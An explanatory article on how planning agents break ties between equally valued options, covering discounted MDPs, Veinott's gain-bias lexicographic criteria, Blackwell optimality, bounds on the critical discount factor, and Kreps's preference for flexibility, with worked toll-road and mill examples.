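# Tie-breaking and lexical ordering of outcomes in planning agents' value functions

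## Why outcomes that cost the same now still need ranking

A planning agent is a person, firm or program that chooses actions by working out what they lead to. It ranks its options by value, and when two have exactly the same value, it needs a tie-breaking rule to choose between them, such as a second criterion, a coin flip or position in a list. A lexicographic ordering, also called lexical or strict priority, builds such a rule into the ranking by using a second criterion only when options tie on the first. Both subjects are part of the theory of sequential decisions, which Richard Bellman, Ronald Howard and David Blackwell developed around 1960. The same theory underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards.

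Suppose a planner reaches a fork where both roads take one step and charge a toll of 2. The left road leads to a dead end, where nothing more happens, and the right road leads to a mill that pays 1 per step for as long as the planner stays there. If the planner compares only the tolls, the roads tie and it has no reason to prefer either, because it has ignored everything that happens after arrival. If it counts one more step, the right road is ahead, and the lead grows with each further step it counts.

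### The fork as a Markov decision process

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* define it by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and below 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Here the states are the fork, the dead end and the mill. At the fork the actions are *left* and *right*, each with reward −2 (a cost is a negative reward). In the other two states the only action is to stay, with reward 0 at the dead end and 1 at the mill. Let $\gamma = 0.9$.

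A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, possibly at random. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their sum, with each later step's reward multiplied by $\gamma$ once more:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The mill is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and the dead end is worth 0. At the fork, going right is therefore worth $-2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 7$, and going left is worth −2. A planner that flips a coin because the tolls are equal gets 2.5 on average, which is 4.5 less than it would get by going right. A program that always takes the first action in its list loses 9 if *left* is listed first.

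It helps to have a value for single actions too. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. Under the best policy these become $V^*$ and $Q^*$, and the Bellman equation connects them:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s').$$

At the mill, this becomes $10 = 1 + 0.9 \times 10$. At the fork, $Q^*$ is −2 for *left* and 7 for *right*, so $V^*$ is 7. *Value Functions* (Van Roy, 2025) defines a greedy policy as one that, in every state, only picks actions with the highest Q-value. When several actions tie for the highest, the policy may mix among them or stick to one.

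$Q^*$ turns a problem about the whole future into a comparison of a few numbers now. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, deterministic policies to compare. Given $V^*$, computing a greedy policy takes roughly $10^2 \times 4 = 400$ elementary operations.

### Where ties come from

The roads tied at the fork because the planner's horizon was too short. The table gives each road's discounted total when the planner counts only a limited number of steps.

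| Steps counted | Left road | Right road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.1 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.29 |
| 10 | −2 | 3.51 |
| all | −2 | 7 |

Value iteration produces the same numbers. It starts from $V = 0$ everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so a planner that stops after one sweep also gets the tie.

Discounting limits how much value a planner can miss by counting only the first $\tau$ steps. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) bounds the contribution of all later steps at $\gamma^\tau r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ if no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size. At the fork, no reward after the toll exceeds 1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, counting 44 steps gives a value within 0.1 of the true one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 688 steps. When the estimates for both options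 are within 0.1 of their true values, options whose true values differ by more than 0.2 cannot appear tied. A 44-step count would miss a mill that opened at step 50, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ that mill adds only about 0.05 to the value of the road.

A longer horizon doesn't help when the criterion leaves out a real difference. Suppose a third road, also with a toll of 2, reaches the mill after one extra step with no reward. An agent that ranks roads by long-run average reward per step scores both mill roads 1, although their discounted values are 7 and 6.1. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a criterion underselective. Undiscounted totals can have the same fault. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a three-state MDP in which two policies each collect a total reward of 2 and then stay forever in a state with no reward. If one policy collects the 2 at once and the other collects 1 and then 1, their totals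 are equal and their long-run averages are both 0, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ their discounted values are 2 and 1.9.

Some ties persist under any horizon and any criterion the agent would accept, because the options are equal in everything it values. According to *The Fundamental Theorem*, ties can be extremely common for this reason alone. If an action is duplicated with the same rewards and transitions, the copy ties with the original wherever the original was best. Van Roy gives a less artificial example, a robot that mops up spills in a corridor of five cells. When the floor is clean, the robot's best move from any of the three middle cells leaves it in the centre, and those three cells have exactly the same value.

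A planner often can't tell which kind of tie it has. Van Roy describes a solitaire program that deals with this rather neatly. The cards are all visible from the start, so there is no chance in the game. For each possible move the program plays the game out with a simple scoring rule and records a win or a loss. If several moves led to wins, it picks one of them at random, which costs nothing, since each has a known winning continuation. If every move led to a loss, the moves are level again, but this time the tie may only reflect the weakness of the simulated play, and the program goes back to the scoring rule to choose. Repeated several times over, the scheme won about 70% of games, against 36.6% for a mathematician who had studied the game for years. (The credit for that belongs to the lookahead, of which the tie-breaking is a small part.)

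### Why any tie-breaking rule will do in the standard case

In a finite MDP with $\gamma$ below 1, every policy that is greedy for $Q^*$ is optimal, a result Csaba Szepesvári calls the fundamental theorem of MDPs. Such a policy attains $V^*$ in every state, however it breaks ties. There can be several optimal policies, but they all share one value function, as *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also notes.

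Suppose the mill has two cranks, A and B, and turning either gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, both have a Q-value of 10. Whatever rule the planner uses to choose between them, after $k$ turns it has collected a discounted reward of $1 + 0.9 + \cdots + 0.9^{k-1} = 10(1 - 0.9^k)$, and the rewards still to come are worth $10 \times 0.9^k$, discounted back to the start. The two parts add up to 10 for every $k$. By the 44th turn the part still to come is below 0.1, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. The planner therefore collects the full 10 whichever crank it chooses on each turn.

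*Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári, 2023) proves the general case in the same way. Here $T_\pi V$ is the value of taking one step by policy $\pi$ and then receiving $V$ of the state reached. If $\pi$ is greedy for $Q^*$, each of its choices attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, so $T_\pi V^* = V^*$. Applying $T_\pi$ any number of times therefore leaves $V^*$ unchanged. But repeatedly applying $T_\pi$ to any starting function produces a sequence that converges to $V^\pi$, because each application shrinks the distance to $V^\pi$ by at least the factor $\gamma$. Starting from $V^*$, the sequence is constant and converges to $V^\pi$, so $V^\pi = V^*$.

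This holds whichever maximising action $\pi$ takes. The tie-breaking rule can even change from step to step, because each greedy step preserves $V^*$. The result therefore covers choosing at random whenever several actions appear optimal, which is the rule in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025).

"Harmless" here means that the agent loses none of its own value, but other people may care a good deal which of the tied options it takes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an AI agent that maximises a proxy reward because its designer's real preferences are too complex to write down exactly. Two outcomes with equal proxy reward may differ greatly in value to the designer because the proxy leaves out something the designer cares about. The theorem does not protect against this omission.

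### Where the theorem stops applying

The proof requires exact values, discounting and a single scalar reward, which in turn requires complete preferences. Ties begin to matter when one of these four conditions fails.

Near-ties can lose more value than exact ties. If the agent's choice at each step falls short of the best true Q-value by at most $\delta$, the same argument bounds the total loss by $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\delta = 0.01$, that bound is 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Rounding can also create ties. In the example of 2 at once against two instalments of 1, the gap between the discounted values is exactly $1 - \gamma$, so a discount factor very close to 1 shrinks a real difference towards machine precision. Dewanto and Gallagher advise against discount factors too close to 1 for the related reason that finite-precision results then approach those of the underselective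 criteria.

Without discounting, expected future reward need not shrink over time, so the agent can keep choosing actions that are tied for best without ever receiving that reward.

Completeness is the assumption that for any two options, the agent considers at least one to be as good as the other. Two options are tied if the agent considers each at least as good as the other. If it considers neither at least as good as the other, it has no ranking of the pair, and assigning them equal numbers would wrongly represent them as tied.

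That leaves the single scalar reward. An agent may care about two things and refuse to trade one for the other, and then it has to compare lists of numbers. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the usual definition of a lexicographic comparison. For two lists $u$ and $v$ of length $d$,

$$u >_{\text{lex}} v \iff u_1 = v_1, \ldots, u_{k-1} = v_{k-1} \text{ and } u_k > v_k \text{ for some } k \le d.$$

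A lexical ordering ranks two outcomes by the first entry that differs. If the entries are the probability of staying safe and the expected reward, then (0.91, 1) beats (0.90, 1000), and (0.90, 5) beats (0.90, 1). In an illustration by Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent plans four steps ahead, and some moves carry a 0.1 probability of an unsafe outcome. From one state, the best plan gives up a high reward for a safer path. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the agent takes the one with the higher reward. Reward affects this ranking only when safety is tied, so an agent that broke those ties at random would ignore reward entirely.

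### Two meanings of "lexical"

Lexical ordering is named after dictionaries, which order words by first letter, then second, and so on. The term has two easily confused uses. One is the priority among criteria just defined. Van Roy uses it this way when he ranks policies by long-run average reward and breaks ties by the reward received before they settle into their long-run behavior.

An agent can also break ties by label or index, as when a program takes whichever tied action comes first in its list. Marklund and colleagues do something similar so that their model selects a single policy. They number all possible probability distributions over outcomes, and the agent aims for the lowest-numbered distribution among those that maximise expected proxy reward. If several policies produce that distribution, it takes the lowest-numbered policy. The numbering is arbitrary, so a lower number doesn't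 mean a better distribution or policy.

An index can serve as the last entry in a lexicographic comparison. In a program it may look like a priority such as safety, since both involve sorting by one key and then another, but the two behave differently when the options are renamed. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) contains a short proof that no deterministic rule for a tie between two actions can respect a swap of their labels. Swapping A and B leaves the tied set {A, B} unchanged, so a deterministic rule has to return the same label as before, which now belongs to the other action. A fair coin avoids this problem because it treats both labels alike. A priority for safety also avoids it, because the planner still takes the safer road if the safer and cheaper roads exchange names.

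## Ranking by the whole future stream of rewards

Long-run average reward ranks the direct road to the mill equal to the one that takes an extra step. A discount factor of 0.9 separates them, but someone has to choose that value, and a different choice can reverse some rankings. For example, a single reward of 10 now is worth 10 whatever the discount factor $\gamma$, while a reward of 1 per step forever, starting now, is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. The two are equal at $\gamma = 0.9$, and the single reward is worth more below that value and less above it.

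Howard avoided the choice in 1960 by ranking policies by average reward. In 1962, Blackwell looked instead for policies that are optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher trace how Arthur Veinott joined the two approaches in 1969 with a sequence of increasingly fine criteria that starts with Howard's and ends with Blackwell's. The sequence is a lexicographic ordering, and its priorities follow from the algebra of discounting, so nobody has to set them by hand.

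### Gain and bias

Let $r_t$ be the expected reward at step $t$, so that a policy and a starting state together give one stream of numbers. The gain is the long-run average of the stream:

$$g = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,(r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{T-1}).$$

Rewards on finitely many steps do not affect the gain. A bonus of 1,000,000 on the first step adds 1,000,000$/T$ to the average over $T$ steps, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. The gain is also largely insensitive to order. Rearranging the rewards cannot change it if no reward moves more than some fixed number of places, but other rearrangements can. For example, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has gain 1/2, but rearranging its rewards as 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … gives a gain of 2/3. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, incorrectly claims that no rearrangement can change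 the gain.

The bias adds up the differences between the rewards and the gain:

$$h = \sum_{t} (r_t - g).$$

The fast road to the mill gives −2, 1, 1, 1, …, with gain 1. The first reward is 3 below the gain and the rest equal it, so the bias is −3. The slow road gives −2, 0, 1, 1, … and has a bias of −4. The fast road therefore ranks higher by 1, which is the milling reward lost to the delay on the slow road.

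This sum may not converge when rewards cycle. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, describes a choice between two loops, one with rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other with rewards 0, 2, 0, 2, …. Both have gain 1. In the first loop, the running total of reward minus gain alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The usual remedy, which Zurek and Chen (2025) also adopt in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, is to take the long-run average of the running total. That makes the bias 0.5 for the first loop and −0.5 for the second. *The Asymptotic Behavior of Undiscounted Value Iteration in Markov Decision Problems* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a related quantity, the best total over $n$ steps minus $n$ times the best gain, to converge without such averaging.

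### Expanding the discounted value

Gain and bias are the first two terms of a series for the discounted value. Write each reward as $r_t = g + d_t$, where $d_t$ is its difference from the gain, and let $\varepsilon = 1 - \gamma$. The constant part of the stream is worth $g/\varepsilon$. For the remainder, the binomial theorem gives

$$\gamma^t = (1-\varepsilon)^t = 1 - t\varepsilon + \frac{t(t-1)}{2}\varepsilon^2 - \cdots$$

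Multiplying by $d_t$, summing over $t$ and collecting powers of $\varepsilon$ gives

$$V_\gamma = \frac{g}{\varepsilon} + \sum_t d_t \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_t t\,d_t \;+\; \varepsilon^2 \sum_t \frac{t(t-1)}{2}\,d_t \;-\; \cdots$$

The first coefficient is the gain and the second is the bias. The third is higher when the same surplus arrives earlier. Collecting terms in this way is legitimate for small $\varepsilon$ if the differences $d_t$ die away geometrically, which they do in a finite MDP under a fixed policy unless the rewards cycle. With cycles the series still exists, but the sums have to be averaged as above. For Schneckenreither's first loop, for instance,

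$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{1+\gamma},$$

and the second term goes to the bias, 0.5, as $\gamma$ goes to 1. (Much of the literature expands in the interest rate $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ instead. The later coefficients are different numbers, but two streams first differ at the same place and in the same direction, so the ranking is unaffected.)

Now subtract the series of one policy from that of another. Suppose the first coefficient that differs belongs to $\varepsilon^k$, and the difference there is $a_k$. Then

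$$V_\gamma - V'_\gamma = \varepsilon^k\,(a_k + a_{k+1}\varepsilon + a_{k+2}\varepsilon^2 + \cdots).$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the bracket approaches $a_k$, so the sign of $a_k$ decides which policy is better for every discount factor close enough to 1. Later coefficients affect only how close to 1 the discount factor must be, even if they are enormous and have the opposite sign. Comparing policies at discount factors near 1 is therefore the same as comparing their lists of coefficients lexicographically, gain first, then bias, and so on.

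Veinott's criteria stop the list at a chosen point. A policy $\pi^*$ is $n$-discount optimal if, against every other policy $\pi$ and from every state,

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \frac{V^{\pi^*}_\gamma - V^{\pi}_\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^n} \ge 0.$$

With $n = -1$ this is gain optimality. With $n = 0$ it is bias optimality, meaning the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain. A policy that meets the criterion for every $n$ is Blackwell optimal. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) state the equivalence with the lexicographic comparison as a theorem and credit it to Veinott.

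The comparison also ends after finitely many terms. In an MDP with $N$ states, a policy that is optimal through order $N-2$ is Blackwell optimal. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that the order needed grows only like $\sqrt{N}$ if all transitions are deterministic and the rewards are bounded whole numbers.

### Pairs of streams

Each pair in this table first differs in a different column.

| Stream | Gain | Bias | Next coefficient | Discounted value |
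| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 | 0 | 0 | $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| | | | | |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 | −1 | 0 | $1/(1-\gamma) - 1$ |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 | 0 | 0 | $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| | | | | |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0, … | 0 | 1 | −1 | $\gamma = 1 - (1-\gamma)$ |

In the first pair, the steady income ranks higher because it has the larger gain, although the payment's bias is larger by 10. The discounting agent prefers the steady income only when $\gamma > 0.9$. The streams in the second pair have equal gains, and missing the first reward lowers the discounted value by exactly 1 at every discount factor, so the ranking does not depend on $\gamma$. The streams in the third pair have the same gain and the same total, and their discounted values differ by $1-\gamma$, the same difference as between the reward of 2 paid at once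 and paid in two instalments.

Other pairs differ even more subtly. The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, … have the same gain, bias and next coefficient (0, 2 and −2 respectively). Their values are $1 + \gamma^2$ and $2\gamma$, which differ by $(1-\gamma)^2$, or one millionth at $\gamma = 0.999$.

*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines a policy as bias optimal if its shortfall from the best discounted value goes to zero as $\gamma$ goes to 1. The stream 0, 1, 0, 0, … meets this standard when the alternative is 1, 0, 0, 0, …, because its shortfall is $1-\gamma$. It is not Blackwell optimal, because Blackwell optimality requires the shortfall to be exactly zero once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Gain optimality is far more lenient and allows the shortfall to stay at 1,000,000 as $\gamma$ goes to 1, or even to grow, provided that it grows more slowly than $1/(1-\gamma)$.

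The overtaking criterion compares running totals of undiscounted rewards. One stream is at least as good as another if, for any positive amount, however small, its running total eventually never trails by more than that amount. This ranks 1, 1, 1, … above 0, 1, 1, …. It cannot rank 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … against 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, because the first stream is ahead by 1 after every odd number of steps and behind by 1 after every even number. This lead averages to zero over time, so the two streams tie under the averaged version of the criterion. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) notes that this version is equivalent to bias optimality, and the two streams have the same bias, −0.5. The next coefficient after the bias ranks the first stream higher, and that stream is worth more at every discount factor, by $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$.

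### Improving the gain first and the bias second

Policy iteration, Howard's method for finding good policies, alternates between computing the values of the current policy and looking for a better action in each state. Under average reward, each state has two values, its gain and its bias. The improvement step first compares actions by the expected gain of the next state. It then compares the actions tied for the highest expected gain by their immediate reward plus the expected bias of the next state. If the current action is among the best, the policy keeps it.

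The starting policy goes left at the fork, to the dead end. Under this policy, the mill has gain 1 and bias 0, the dead end has gain 0 and bias 0, and the extra stretch on the slow road has gain 1 and bias −1.

| Road | Gain of next state | Reward plus bias of next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left, to the dead end | 0 | −2 + 0 = −2 |
| Fast road to the mill | 1 | −2 + 0 = −2 |
| Slow road to the mill | 1 | −2 − 1 = −3 |

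The first comparison eliminates the dead end and the second picks the fast road. Another round changes nothing, so the method stops. Running the comparisons in the opposite order would be a mistake, because on the last column alone the dead end ties with the fast road, and the policy that goes left even has the higher bias at the fork, −2 against −3. Bias measures a stream's rewards relative to its own gain, so a stream with a gain of zero is compared with a low baseline.

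Zurek and Chen describe the two comparisons as separate problems. The planner has to steer towards the best region of the state space and then do well inside it. If it can get from every state to every other, the best gain is the same everywhere, so the first problem disappears.

Comparing actions by gain and then by bias is enough to find the best gain, but it can miss the best bias. In Schneckenreither's example, one loop pays 0, 2 and the other pays 2, 0. Suppose the current policy always takes the first loop, which gives a bias of −0.5. Taking the second loop once and then returning to the first gives 2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, which also has a bias of −0.5. The two actions tie, so the method keeps the current one and stops, although always taking the second loop would give a bias of 0.5. Comparing the next term would have broken the tie, because the detour adds $2 - 2\gamma = 2(1-\gamma)$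 to the discounted value. Allamigeon and colleagues prove more generally that a policy is optimal at one order if no change of action in a single state improves it through the next order.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* turns the extra check into a second average-reward problem. This problem includes only the actions that survive the first two comparisons, and the reward in each state is the negative of that state's bias. Under the best policy in Schneckenreither's example, the state where the loops split has bias 0.5. The other state of the 2, 0 loop has bias −0.5, and the other state of the 0, 2 loop has bias 1.5, because the 2 is still to come. The new rewards average 0 around the first loop and −1 around the second, so solving the second problem correctly selects the first loop. In practice, the biases and the surviving actions are only estimated, so the target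 is a policy close to bias optimal.

Schneckenreither's algorithm handles the same tie with two discount factors. It subtracts the average reward and discounts what is left. At 0.999, the learned values of the two actions are 0.493 and 0.492, which the algorithm treats as tied. It then compares the estimates at 0.8, 0.555 and 0.145, and takes the 2, 0 loop. Breaking the tie correctly matters more here than in an ordinary discounted problem, because although a single detour through the wrong loop leaves the bias unchanged, a detour on every visit lowers it by 1.

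### What the priority of gain costs

A Blackwell-optimal agent offered either a reward of 1,000,000 now or 0.001 on every step forever takes the 0.001, because the gains (long-run average rewards per step) are 0 and 0.001. It would make the same choice if the single reward were a trillion, since no single reward affects the gain. The agent won't give up any amount of gain for a one-time reward, however large, so its preferences violate the continuity axiom of utility theory.

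A discounting agent does have an exchange rate. An extra 0.001 per step is worth $0.001/(1-\gamma)$ to it now.

| Discount factor | Present worth of 0.001 per step |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000 |
| 0.999999999 | 1,000,000 |

The agent prefers the income only if $1 - \gamma$ is below one in a billion. Even without discounting, the income takes a billion steps to add up to the payment, which is almost 32 years at one step per second or about 2.7 million years at one step per day.

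Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a discount factor can also represent the chance that the process ends, since maximising a discounted total is the same as maximising the undiscounted total of a process that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. On this reading, the Blackwell-optimal choice is right for an agent only if the agent estimates the chance of stopping at less than one in a billion per step. It is hard to think of a machine or a firm for which that estimate would be reasonable. Also, if the agent knows its gains only to within 0.01, it has given up a guaranteed million for a difference of 0.001 that may be a measurement error.

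Ranking by gain and then by bias still works well when the sacrifices are small, as with the fast and slow roads, which differ by one unit of milling. A strict order causes problems when the agent would be willing to trade some of one quantity for more of the other.

### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

The series argument proves only that some discount factor is close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell optimal. It exists in any finite MDP because the discounted value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, so two such values are either always equal or equal at only finitely many points. With finitely many deterministic policies and states,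 there is a last crossing below 1, and no ranking changes above it.

An agent that knew this number could find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem with a slightly higher $\gamma$. Earlier work often confused it with the value of $\gamma$ from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik show the difference with an example in which an agent chooses once among three reward streams, each followed by zeros.

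| Discount factor | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 6, −8 | 0, 8/3, −16/9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| approaching 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.89 |

The first stream is the Blackwell-optimal choice and is optimal at every discount factor from 0.5 up, but the third stream ties with it at 0.75. An agent that plans with 0.75 could therefore choose the third stream, which is worse than the first at every other discount factor above 0.5. This tie is the only reason the Blackwell discount factor here is 0.75 rather than 0.5.

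The example also shows that the first stream is optimal at low discount factors, stops being optimal at higher ones, and then becomes optimal again. So even if the chosen policy stops changing as $\gamma$ rises, it may change again at a still higher $\gamma$. According to *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026), the range of discount factors always splits into finitely many segments, and a single policy is optimal throughout each one. But Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the number of segments has no general limit. Even with only two policies, they can build a problem in which the better policy switches any number of times, at discount factors chosen in advance.

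Denis makes a related case with a simpler problem. An agent can stay where it is and collect a small reward $\epsilon$ per step, or walk for $H$ steps without reward to a place that pays 1 per step. Staying is worth $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and walking is worth $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent stays exactly when $\epsilon > \gamma^H$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the discount factor has to exceed these values before the agent sets off:

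| Length of the walk | Discount factor must exceed | Chance that a random $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 is high enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.631 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.955 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9954 | 0.46% |

Denis remarks that people who build learning systems usually set the discount factor to around 0.9 without giving a reason. That value works for the 10-step walk but fails for the other two.

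Even with a high enough $\gamma$, an agent that plans approximately may choose the wrong policy. In the 100-step walk, $\gamma = 0.96$ is high enough, and walking is worth about 0.42 while staying is worth 0.25. An algorithm that guarantees a policy within 0.2 of the best may still return the policy that stays, although its gain is a hundredth of what is available. Denis reports experiments in which learning algorithms with this kind of guarantee make this mistake.

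### Bounds on the critical value

An agent that doesn't know the Blackwell discount factor can use a value that is certain to lie above it. Grand-Clément and Petrik found the first such bound that needs no assumptions about how the states connect. They treat each crossing point as a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The number 1 is also a root, and any two different roots of such a polynomial must be separated by a minimum distance that depends on its degree and the size of its coefficients.

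The resulting bound is safe but very cautious. For the fork with just the dead end and the mill, any discount factor $\gamma$ above zero works, but the bound puts the required value at about $1 - 1.3 \times 10^{-18}$, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to 1.

Allamigeon and colleagues get much closer. They show that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, and these comparisons lead to polynomials of about half the degree, with smaller coefficients. Suppose there are $N$ states, whole-number rewards of size at most $W$, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of $1/M$. Then every discount factor that satisfies

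$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} < \frac{1}{4WM^{N-1}\binom{N+1}{\lfloor (N+1)/2 \rfloor}}$$

is high enough. For the same fork, with $N = 3$, $W = 2$ and $M = 1$, the right-hand side is 1/48, so any $\gamma$ above 48/49, or about 0.98, is safe. For a problem with 10 states, rewards up to 10 and probabilities in tenths, the bound of 2023 requires $1-\gamma$ to be around $10^{-572}$. The new one requires about $5 \times 10^{-14}$.

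Further improvement can't be large in the worst case, because some problems need a discount factor that extreme. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one with only 10 states. The agent can stay put for a reward of 0, or take a reward of −19 to attempt a chain of nine transitions, each of which succeeds with probability 1/10. A failure sends it back to the start. At the end of the chain, it receives 1 per step forever. (Adding 9 to every reward puts them all between −10 and 10 and changes no ranking.) An agent that keeps trying eventually reaches the end, so trying has gain 1 and staying has gain 0, and a Blackwell-optimal agent tries. But it needs a billion attempts on average, and their rewards total −19 billion on average. A discounting agent tries only if $1-\gamma$ is below about $5 \times 10^{-11}$. The choice is like the earlier one between the million and the 0.001.

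Even with deterministic transitions, the critical value can approach 1 faster than any fixed power of the number of states would suggest, though Allamigeon and colleagues leave a wide gap between the best upper and lower bounds for this case. Such hard cases may be rare. Smoothed analysis studies how an algorithm performs after small random changes to the numbers in a problem, and *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) applies this to deterministic two-player games, treating the critical value as a function of the rewards.

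The computing time needed when the discount factor is very close to 1 depends on the method. The known bounds for policy iteration grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so they are too large to be useful when $1-\gamma$ is $10^{-14}$. The time for linear programming depends instead on the number of digits in $1-\gamma$, and Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to show that a Blackwell-optimal policy of an MDP can be found in polynomial time. The alternative is to work on the coefficients directly, one order after another. One such method solves three linear programs at each order, or $3(N+1)$ in all. Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation of it in 2023.

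For some families of problems, a single discount factor works for every problem. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to train language models to reason. Each problem in the training set ends after a limited number of steps and has a critical discount factor below 1. Because the set is finite, the largest of these critical factors is also below 1. Any $\gamma$ between that maximum and 1 leads to policies that are also optimal without discounting. Discounting then only breaks ties, favouring the shorter of two routes to the same reward.

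### Settling for nearly the best gain

An agent that only needs a gain close to the best doesn't need a discount factor above the critical value. Zurek and Chen restate an earlier result of theirs about running value iteration for $n$ sweeps with $1/(1-\gamma)$ set to $n/(2\log n)$, which gives a discount factor of about 0.998 for 10,000 sweeps. The gain of the policy that is greedy with respect to the resulting values is below the best gain by at most a constant times $(\log n)/n$. The constant grows with the time a policy can take to settle permanently into a region, which can be very long even where steering is trivial.

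In their newer analysis, they replace it with the gain-dropping time, which is the longest time, on average, that any policy can spend on actions that lower the best gain still attainable. Going left at the fork is such an action, and the agent can take it only once, so the gain-dropping time is 1. It is 0 when the best gain is the same from every state. A policy's loss of gain is at most the gain-dropping time multiplied by the error in the first comparison, plus the error in the second.

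One of the algorithms that Zurek and Chen build on this analysis needs no discount factor. It first runs $n$ sweeps of undiscounted value iteration and estimates the gain as the average rise in the values per sweep, which is 1 at the mill. It then runs $n$ more sweeps, each time subtracting this estimate and mixing the new values with those from the start of this second phase, which makes the values settle. Its guarantees cover only the gain, so an agent that relied on them could still take the slow road to the mill.

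## Ranking by what remains achievable when later goals are unknown

Gain, bias and discounted value can rank two options only if the planner knows what rewards each leads to. Sometimes it has to choose before it knows its goal, as when a student picks school subjects before picking a career. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s under the name "preference for flexibility". More recently, AI researchers have proposed several measures of how much an agent could still achieve from a given state.

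### Preference for flexibility

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who chooses an opportunity set, or menu, and later picks one item from it. She has a preference for flexibility if she considers every menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. If she already knows what she will want, a menu is exactly as good as its best item, and economists call this value the menu's indirect utility. The menu {fish, meat} then ties with {fish} if she prefers fish. Kreps also allows {fish, meat} to be strictly better than both {fish} and {meat}, which makes sense if she may want either dish later.

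One more condition is needed: if adding some items to a menu brings no gain, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first brings none either. A person who meets both conditions acts as if she had a list of possible future tastes $s$ and valued each menu $A$ by

$$V(A) = \sum_s \max_{x \in A} u(x,s).$$

Suppose fish adds 1/2 under one taste and nothing under the other, and meat does the reverse. Then {fish} and {meat} are worth 1/2 each, and {fish, meat} is worth 1.

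The formula does not separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. The two halves could come from two equally likely tastes that each give utility 1, or from a taste for fish with probability 3/4 and utility 2/3 and a taste for meat with probability 1/4 and utility 2. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, identifies this problem and solves it by letting the person's ranking of menus depend on information she receives. The list of tastes isn't unique in Kreps's model either. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, make it essentially unique by letting menus contain lotteries. They also allow a preference for commitment, so a dieter may prefer a menu with the cake removed.

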